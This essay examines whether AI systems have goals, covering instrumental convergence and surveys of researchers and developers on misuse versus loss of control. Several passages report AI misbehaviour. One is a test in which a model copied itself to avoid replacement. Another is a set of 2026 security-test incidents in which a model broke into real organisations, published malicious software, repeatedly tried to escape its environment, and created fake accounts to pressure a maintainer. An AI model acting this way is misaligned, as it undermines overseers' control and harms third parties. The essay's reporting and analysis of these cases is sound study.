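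A rough test of goal-directed behaviour is to block a system's route to a result and see whether it finds another. A chess program looks for a new attack when its first is blocked, whereas a stone rolling downhill stops at a wall. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle scores low on most of them, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are modest agents, although nobody supposes that the vacuum cleaner has an inner life.

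Chai and Railton's discussion of AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, bears directly on Lovelace's objection. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and found moves that no person had taught it. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. The aim of winning still came from people. Chai and Railton say this is true of most current AI agents, whose users or makers set the final goal while the systems form sub-goals and plans for reaching it. Samuel could have accepted that description, since the sub-goals are his "subsidiary intentions". So even if it is largely correct that an AI system's final goals come from people, we can't predict from this which sub-goals it will adopt on the way.

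### Why a system might avoid being switched off

A chess program never tries to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it considers only moves on a board, and none of them affects the plug. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents able to reason about the wider world tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, even when their final goals are very different. Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources among these sub-goals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that an intelligent agent that can create sub-goals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it, even if nobody tells it to survive.

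Suppose that a system completes a task 90% of the time if people leave it running, and that there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it could disable the switch without otherwise affecting its work, that chance would rise to 90%. The gain of 18 percentage points is the same whether the task is to fetch coffee or to cure a disease, and it doesn't depend on fear of death, evolution or consciousness.

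The calculation does depend on several assumptions, any of which may be false of a real system:

- The system chooses whatever makes success most likely. A model that mostly imitates a helpful assistant, or follows habits from its training, may not choose in this way.
- It can represent the possibility that someone will switch it off, and connects this with failing at the task.
- It can prevent the switch-off cheaply. If interfering with the switch carried a 30% chance that someone would notice and stop the system for good, it would expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 successes, fewer than if it had left the switch alone.
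- Nobody else will finish the job. If another copy of the system would take over, a switch-off costs little.
- Its goal gives no credit for stopping when told. If an obedient stop counted as 0.9 of a success, the system would expect 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.90 either way and would gain nothing by touching the switch.

Designers could aim for that last result, but they would have to set the value of stopping at exactly 0.9. If it were higher, the system would gain by provoking people into switching it off, and if it were lower, the system would gain by preventing them from doing so. The designers would also have to instil that value through training.

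Philosophers have questioned how general the thesis is. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were assigned at random. Gallow found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and keep more options open for later, but found no general tendency towards self-preservation or the other items on Bostrom's list. Gallow concluded that the analysis gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

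Gallow's result differs from the simple calculation because many random desires are satisfied just as well when the agent is off. The calculation starts with a task that requires the system to be running, which is the kind of task people give AI systems. Gallow's criticism is therefore stronger against claims about every possible mind than against worries about a system that has been given such a task. But developers also train these systems to accept interruption, and a fair estimate of the risk has to include that training.

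Mitchell objects that the argument rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. She told Quanta Magazine that if you ask her for a cup of coffee, she does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop her. This is a good reason to reject the picture of a machine that would turn the planet into paper clips. But a person fetching coffee still looks both ways before crossing the road. She takes only modest care because she has many other things to value and little reason to expect interference. Whether an AI system would be as moderate depends on what it has learned in training to value besides the task.

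Mitchell also cites the writer Ted Chiang, who thinks people have modelled the ruthless AI they fear on the corporation, which pursues profit whatever the consequences. If Chiang is right about corporations, they count against the view that only living things pursue goals relentlessly, although they are made up of people with drives of their own.

Experiments on self-preservation are easy to misdescribe. In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it was to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine went back to the transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also planted an email about the company's plans to drop that goal and replace the model, with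 a description of how the model might copy itself. The researchers thus supplied most of the assumptions behind the model's behavior. Their test shows that a model can adopt self-preservation as a means when someone sets up those conditions, but not that models do so unprompted, and it doesn't support Hinton's further claim that they want to survive "like we do".

### The break-ins of 2026

In a later series of incidents, nobody had planned the harm. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5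 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Supporters of the no-volition view can find a good deal of support here. People told the models to attack something and removed the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The partner made a mistake with the connection, and Anthropic believes none of this would have happened without that mistake. The models never departed from the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other systems and no attempt to hide what the models had done. One model stopped once it worked out that its surroundings were real, although it kept going in most of Anthropic's reruns.

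The other side can point out that nobody wanted these organisations attacked, and that the models harmed them while pursuing a task people had set. Mythos 5 passes the rough test of goal-directed behaviour because it looked for another route whenever one failed. When Anthropic reran it from various points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

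The incidents also bear on the claim that a program does what its makers built it to do. Mythos 5 used biased reasoning to explain away signs that its surroundings were real. Anthropic searched the model's training for a single cause and did not find one, though it found that extra training on respecting limits reduced the problem. In separate tests on ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundaries of its environment in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. So developers can change such behaviour a great deal even when they did not choose it and cannot say where it came from.

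In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and that the models were also at fault, through "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Both terms come from the intentional stance. They help predict what a model will do next but leave open whether it wants anything.

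The finding that the models concealed nothing is Anthropic's own and applies only to those four cases. A fifth case came to light in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. Boudry would call this only the appearance of deception, because the model had nothing to gain for itself, but the fake accounts could have misled their target regardless of whether it did.

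Pinker argued that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant, and so would not wreak havoc through a misunderstanding. The British tests suggest that understanding is not enough to prevent harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

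No model resisted being switched off in these incidents, so they are not evidence of a drive to survive. They do show the weakness of relying on an off switch. Anthropic could have stopped any of the four tests it described in September at any time, but each ran for about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic did not find one of the incidents, from January, until August.

The incidents also bear on who "people" refers to in the conclusion of the no-volition argument. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, worries that talk of scheming machines hides the part companies play in setting a system's goals, and holds that the future depends on "how people use or refuse it". The incidents support his point about responsibility, since Anthropic trained the models, its partner left the connection open, and the British institute chose to allow internet access. But all three were testing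 the models for safety and none intended the attacks, so a rule aimed only at malicious users would not have applied to them.

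## How many technically trained people see AI as a tool without goals

Few researchers have tried to count the technically trained people who believe that AI has no will of its own. Field (2025) came closest in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 AI professionals. Of these, 37% agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". The no-volition view also holds that all the danger comes from people, which the question did not cover.

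### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. Every participant had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. The results are therefore weak evidence about web developers and other programmers who use AI without training models.

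The survey's statements came from interviews about risk that Vael Gates held with about 100 AI researchers in 2022. Field used the language model Claude to pick out the objections in 42 of the transcripts and reworked the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so 3 is neutral. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

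| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Industry average | Academic average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.21 | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
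| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

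The group averages come from very few people. Field's chart of respondents' occupations gives the total as 111, but its percentages fit about 86 answers. The averages in the table fit groups of 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers. If one industry respondent had strongly disagreed with the tool statement instead of strongly agreeing, the group's average would have been 3.21 rather than 3.50. The gap between industry and academics on that statement could easily be due to chance. The gap between industry and safety researchers is wider, but it is based on only about 21 people.

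The overall figure of 37% is only a little more reliable. Even if the 111 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 46%. But nine out of ten people invited did not respond, and Field suspects that people already interested in safety were more likely to take part. If so, more than 37% of machine-learning researchers probably hold the tool view.

### Tools that nobody can switch off

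Field also found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as controllable tool". The opposite cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. It was more common among safety researchers and people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety.

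The correlations don't establish Field's conclusion that AI experts hold two distinct worldviews, because they would look much the same if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks. Some of the correlations are also weak, since Field counted any that were statistically significant and at least 0.25.

The industry respondents only partly fit the "controllable tool" description. They agreed more than any other group that AIs will be tools without goals, but on balance they disagreed that we can always turn AIs off. They also disagreed slightly more strongly than the safety researchers that safety work wastes time. With 14 people, this pattern may be due to chance, but seeing AIs as tools without goals is compatible with doubting that we can always turn them off. A computer virus has no goals, yet it can be hard to stop once it has spread.

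The wording of the off-switch statement also matters, because "always" is a strong word. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports how confident practitioners were that operators could regain control of a rogue AI system built for cyber operations. Of those practitioners, 48% chose the option "depends entirely on implementation", 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Many of Field's respondents might also have chosen "it depends" if the questionnaire had allowed it.

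### Agreeing that AI has no drives and that it will develop them

On average, the industry respondents leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives (mean 3.50) and that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs (mean 3.36), although these claims seem to contradict each other.

At least some people in every group did not treat the two claims as opposites. If everyone had, a person who gave one claim a 4 would have given the other a 2, and the two averages would add up to 6. Instead, they add up to 6.86 for industry, 6.44 for academics and 6.28 for safety researchers.

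The published averages don't show that anyone agreed with both statements. Suppose that seven of the 14 industry respondents agreed that AIs will be tools and were neutral about drives, five agreed with the statement about drives and were neutral about tools, and two were neutral about both. This would give exactly the published averages without anyone contradicting themselves. Only the individual answers could show whether anyone agreed with both.

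Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Others may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, as people often do on questionnaires.

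Someone could also agree with both claims about drives without being confused, if they took "future AIs" to mean the products of the next ten years and "sufficiently advanced AIs" to mean something much later. One of Field's respondents wrote that large language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe "are talking exclusively about LLMs". These two may not disagree. Only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, so many could have been sure that today's models have no goals but undecided about their successors.

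A larger survey on a related question shows how much answers can depend on the date asked about. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences whether AI systems have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from a point of view. The researchers who estimated probabilities for fixed dates gave a median of 1% for May 2024, when the survey took place, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. If researchers think about goals in the same way, answers to a question that gives no date will mix views about the present with views about the end of the century.

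Having experiences is different from having goals, and the researchers seemed aware of distinctions like this. Dreksler and colleagues asked which jobs an AI without subjective experience could do as well as a human. Most of the American public thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a human as a therapist, as a judge or in writing a complex book. There was no job or ability on the list that most of the researchers surveyed thought required it.

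### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence comes from questions about technical terms. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with different goals tend to share sub-goals, were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. They were also less likely, by 29% to 41%, to expect AIs to be tools without goals.

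The survey's abstract overstates how unfamiliar respondents were with instrumental convergence. It reports that only 21% "had heard of" the term, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more.

The link with scepticism is also weaker than Field implies by calling it strong. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that risks are overstated was -0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation). The 29% represents about seven of the roughly 23 people who knew the term well, so the gap between 29% and 41% would vanish if two or three more of them had agreed.

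A stronger result involves the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But part of this gap probably comes from the seven safety researchers, whose average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, a little over 20% of the others who knew it agreed with the statement.

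Worry may lead people to learn the vocabulary, as the safety researchers illustrate. Hardly anyone comes across "instrumental convergence" while building a film recommender. People mostly encounter the term in writing about AI risk, which they are more likely to read if they are already worried, and someone worried enough to join a safety fellowship will learn the terms within weeks. A survey that measures knowledge and opinion at the same time can't show which came first. Each probably influences the other, and a person's job could by itself explain some of the link.

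Other figures in the survey count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. Half the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, although 63% barely knew the name of the thesis that predicts this. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something close to the thesis while barely knowing its name. They might have reached it by their own reasoning or picked it up from films.

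Respondents who didn't know a machine-learning term on the questionnaire may still have understood the idea. For example, 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimisation" or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what many machine-learning engineers do for a living.

Some sceptics know the arguments well. Boudry and Gallow have studied the case for instrumental convergence closely, and each disputes a central part of it. Field's respondents hardly changed their opinions after reading a short passage on AI risk, though a few minutes' reading is weak evidence of what proper study would do.

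Surveying students before and after a compulsory course that covers AI safety would be more informative, because most students who choose an optional course might already be worried. Field's explanation would be much more plausible if the sceptics became less sceptical once they could explain the arguments accurately. If they could explain the arguments and still rejected them, their disagreement would not come from misunderstanding.

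### What developers mean by "just a tool"

Interviews with software developers seem at first to show that the view of AI as having no volition is widespread. *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 people in the software industry, mostly in China, the United States, Singapore and Australia, conducted between April and August 2024. Twelve of them voiced a theme the researchers labelled "AI is just a tool".

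Pan and colleagues asked the developers whether they feared losing their jobs, and the developers called AI a tool as a reason not to. One compared it to a full-featured programming environment, as opposed to a basic text editor, meaning that AI helps programmers without replacing them. Another said, "AI tools are just tools. We don't give them the final say," meaning that a person should make the decisions. Neither was discussing whether an AI system could have goals, and the interview plan had no question about it.

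Someone could hold any of these beliefs without the others. A manager might think that an AI system has no goals and still expect it to replace half the department. A developer might insist on having the final say because the system sometimes pursues the wrong thing. So the 12 out of 19 can't be added to Field's 37% as evidence of the same belief. The proportion would mean little even if the question had been the right one, because the interviewees all used AI tools and were people the researchers knew or had sought out.

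The interviews show how calling something a tool can narrow a person's attention. One project manager complained that people used large models as "a toy or tool" and never considered that what they typed in might leak. The dangers most of the developers raised were that a company's source code or confidential data would reach outsiders, or that a model would reproduce someone else's patented work. These are real risks, and the ones a developer's employer is likely to ask about.

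We can also infer little about what people think AI is from their wish to stay in control of it. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) concludes that developers want AI systems they can steer, and recommends designs that people can observe and interrupt. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence* in JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 24,534 developers, reports that developers' fears "center on losing control". This seems different from the loss of control that safety researchers discuss, because the survey question was about AI in coding and the chapter links the fear to code quality, security and developers' sense of their own competence. A programmer can lose control of a codebase in this sense because a harmless assistant has written more of it than anyone has time to read.

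### Large surveys on other questions

Developers answer many survey questions about AI, but hardly any about its goals. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Its main findings on AI are about how much developers use it, like it and trust its output. About 62% of those who answered had a favourable attitude to using AI tools at work. On trust, 48% said they trusted the output when they could easily check it, and only 7% trusted AI with many tasks, including important decisions.

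These answers would make sense on either theory. A person might say "I trust it when I can verify it" about a calculator's answer, because they could have mistyped a number, or about an employee's work, for quite different reasons. Whether people like AI doesn't show which theory they hold either. In Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,463 developers, about half felt positive about AI and about 40% felt negative. Someone might dislike AI because it threatens their job, or like it because it seems to understand what they want.

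Surveys that ask about dangers are closer to the subject. The 2026 *State of Web Dev AI* survey asked developers which general AI risks concerned them most. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, by the survey's creator, Greif (2026), reports that job loss came first, with military use and environmental damage also high on the list. Greif raises the idea that people who warn about Skynet are "delusional crackpots" and answers "not so fast", but then discusses jobs, the military and data centres without returning to whether an AI could act on its own. Choosing job loss as the greatest concern doesn't show that a developer holds the no-volition view, since someone can believe AI has goals and still worry more about jobs.

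When the same survey asked developers which AI models they paid for, some wrote in Copilot, a product that runs several companies' models. In *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, an episode of the podcast Syntax, Bos and Tolinski (2026) took this as a sign that "people don't know what a model is" and confuse it with the app. The layout of the questionnaire may have caused some of the confusion. The distinction between model and app matters for the question of goals because a company can change an app's instructions in an afternoon, while tendencies that a model picked up in training carry over to every app that uses it.

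Developers' experience has also changed since Field and Pan did their research. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of developers were using AI agents by May 2026, almost twice the share in the company's 2025 survey. An agent that spends an hour trying one fix after another gives its user more reason to think about goals than a program that completes a line of code. It is unknown whether using agents has made developers more likely to credit AI with goals or has just made agents seem ordinary.

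### Hobbyists

Even less is known about hobbyists. Nobody has published a survey like Field's for them, and it is hard to say how many there are. In the web developers' survey, 49% said they used local AI, meaning models that run on their own machines. Bos and Tolinski did not believe this figure, because running a good coding model at home takes expensive hardware, and they suspected that many respondents had misunderstood the term. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* also quotes the survey organisers' warning that developers who already use and care about AI were more likely to take part.

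The closest thing to a study of hobbyists is a set of interviews by Widder and colleagues with contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. According to the summary in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the contributors knew about the ethical problems, but strict rules could lead people to copy the project and continue it outside anyone's control. For people in that position, the pressing danger is what others will do with the software. That is a sensible view of a program that swaps faces, but we can't infer from it what they would think of a system that plans and acts.

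Hobbyists post plenty of opinions about AI on online forums, but researchers have mostly counted the topics they discuss, not the positions they take. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) sorted Reddit discussions of AI by topic and found that the most common was the consciousness and intelligence of AI. That topic would include both users who called ChatGPT glorified autocomplete and users who thought it was becoming conscious.

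## Why many put weapons and human misuse first

A person who thinks AI has no goals can still be afraid of it. People who hold the misuse-first view want to deal with the harm that people do with AI before any other danger. This view overlaps only partly with the weapons-first view, since a fraudster with a chatbot is misusing AI without a weapon, and an army may kill thousands with an AI-guided missile that works exactly as its makers intended. Someone can also hold either view while expecting future machines to have goals, if they think people will do more damage first.

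### The reasons for starting with people

People who put weapons and human misuse first usually argue from intentions. Massacres and frauds require someone who wants them, and people have wanted such things throughout history, while no machine is yet known to have wanted them. This is a good reason to take misuse seriously but a weaker one to dismiss other dangers, because many disasters happen without anyone wanting them and systems that don't exist yet have no track record.

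AI researchers think future AI systems are more likely to be inventive than to seek power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. About 82% of those asked thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits for which the median answer was below an even chance.

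People who put weapons first add that the weapons already exist, so nobody has to forecast what AI will become. Armed forces are also bringing AI close to their most destructive weapons. In the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that policy has kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions. But AI is spreading through the sensing, warning and decision-support systems around those decisions.

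The last part of the argument is that people could cause a disaster by misusing even weak AI. One researcher who answered the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues worried about how people, including armed forces, use "way more 'stupid' AI" than the superintelligence of films. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives this some support, since it treats human extinction as conceivable from AI systems that never reach human-level intelligence. But the danger of weak AI is a reason to worry about accidents as well as misuse. A fairly simple system that helps run a missile-warning network could cause a catastrophe if it failed in a way its operators could not stop.

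The same paper argues that if humanity dies out this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, because a rough estimate based on our survival so far puts the natural risk at about 1% at most. The human activities it lists include bioterrorism and "catastrophic artificial intelligence developments", which people could bring about without meaning to. The argument therefore doesn't prove that people are the real danger rather than AI, though someone might read it that way.

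### Likelier, sooner, or the only danger

Someone who says "the real danger is people" may mean that misuse is more likely than loss of control, that misuse will come sooner, or that loss of control cannot happen. Speakers often switch between these claims, although their consequences are very different.

Suppose, for illustration, that over the next twenty years there is a 20% chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophe, and a 2% chance that a system nobody can stop causes one just as bad. Halving the first chance would lower the risk by ten percentage points, and halving the second would lower it by one. If both precautions cost the same and a government could afford only one, it should choose the one against misuse. But a one-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe is still worth a great deal, so a government that could afford both would have good reason to buy both, unless the chance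 of losing control were actually zero.

Even if misuse is happening now and loss of control is fifteen years away, work on reliable methods of control has to start within five years if they take ten to develop. Researchers distinguish a problem's importance from its urgency. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system may give users exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

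A person can believe that misuse is more likely than loss of control and will come sooner, and still want to prepare for both. Only the belief that loss of control is impossible rules that out, and few people defend it explicitly. Field cites LeCun as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, puts it at 99%. Even LeCun's figure differs from the belief that loss of control is impossible, because it also covers catastrophes that people cause on purpose and leaves room for a loss of control that falls short of ending humanity.

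The two concerns may still compete in practice, because attention and money are limited. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven complains that vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. This political claim could be true even though the two beliefs are compatible.

### What AI researchers name as their greatest worry

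In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
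| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. At most 7.4% mentioned alignment and control or existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about what happens when people deploy it.

The ranking is probably right, but the exact shares depend on how the team sorted the answers. They defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their sample answer is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malice. Overuse and uncritical use don't require malice. The sample answer for alignment and control is about people using AI for high-stakes decisions without establishing that it is aligned, so it describes carelessness as well as a fault in the machine. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes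 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said which use they had in mind. She warns that "misuse" can become a catch-all that hides who is responsible.

Weapons had no category of their own. The nearest was geopolitics, which covers international conflict and received 0.2% of the answers, or about seven people. The team defined malicious use as deliberate harm by members of the public or criminals, but the sample answer for that category mentions armed forces. Other answers about weapons may have been counted there too, but the published figures don't show how many. Respondents were also much less keen on government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare and education, but they could hold that view without thinking weapons were the greatest danger. The survey therefore supports the misuse-first view better than the weapons-first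 view. The survey of web developers that Greif reported gives more support to the weapons-first view, because military use ranked high among AI risks, though below job loss.

Researchers' worries also vary with how capable they expect AI to become. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Some people may put misuse first because they doubt that machines will ever be powerful enough to escape control, whether or not they think machines can have goals.

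### A 5% chance of extinction or something like it

AI Impacts had produced a much more alarming headline the year before. It asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
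| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. The means are much higher because some people gave very large numbers.

People asked how likely loss of control of AI was to end humanity gave higher figures than those asked how likely AI was to do so in any way. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity and can't be more probable than all of them together. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

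AI Impacts did not ask researchers a matching question about extinction through misuse, so its survey doesn't show whether they think misuse or loss of control is more likely to end humanity. But nothing in the figures suggests that they consider loss of control a negligible part of the risk.

For other harms, the same survey supports the misuse-first view. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. People do much of the harm in all four. Grace and colleagues point out, though, that the ratings don't show whether a respondent was concerned about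 a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

### One worry or one probability

These results are compatible, because people with the same beliefs can produce both. Suppose a hundred researchers each think there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and a 90% chance that it floods elections with convincing lies. If a survey asked for their greatest worry, all hundred might name the lies, and a newspaper could report that no AI researcher is most worried about extinction. If the survey instead asked how likely extinction is, they would all say 5%, and the newspaper could report that AI researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of the end of humanity.

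A survey question about people's greatest worry leaves out their second-greatest, and it favours whatever is on their minds that week. Asking for the probability of extinction raises the subject with people who might never have mentioned it, and their estimates don't show how they rank that risk among their other concerns.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults released in September, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm as their greater concern, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. On a separate question, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so at least a quarter of the sample must have put human misuse first and also worried about survival.

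### The quarrel over the two surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, leaves people no room to describe a risk in their own terms, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace and colleagues agree that skill in AI research doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and note that the estimates vary too widely for most of them to be close to the truth.

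Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that respondents had to assume for some questions that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to a separate question about the long-term effects of such machines, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't include that assumption. On the long-term question, the median respondent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance. Van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. That is a fair criticism of the general question, but respondents gave higher estimates when the question mentioned loss of control, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the worrying numbers.

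People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Those who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave far lower figures. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies that a person who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Her point about rounding is convincing, but the second is less so because worry may be what led those researchers to think about the subject.

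Grace also concedes that because the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Respondents' comments suggest that it may be a small part. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore overstated what respondents had said.

Her criticisms of O'Donovan's survey are mainly about who answered it. She compares its 4% response rate with 15% for her own AI Impacts survey, but the two rates are calculated differently. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 who began the survey. The 4% includes only the 4,260 whose answers they kept. AI Impacts' 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, and AI Impacts' rate is still about twice as high. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 each and sent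 an invitation that didn't mention risk, both of which made it less likely that the respondents would be mainly worried people.

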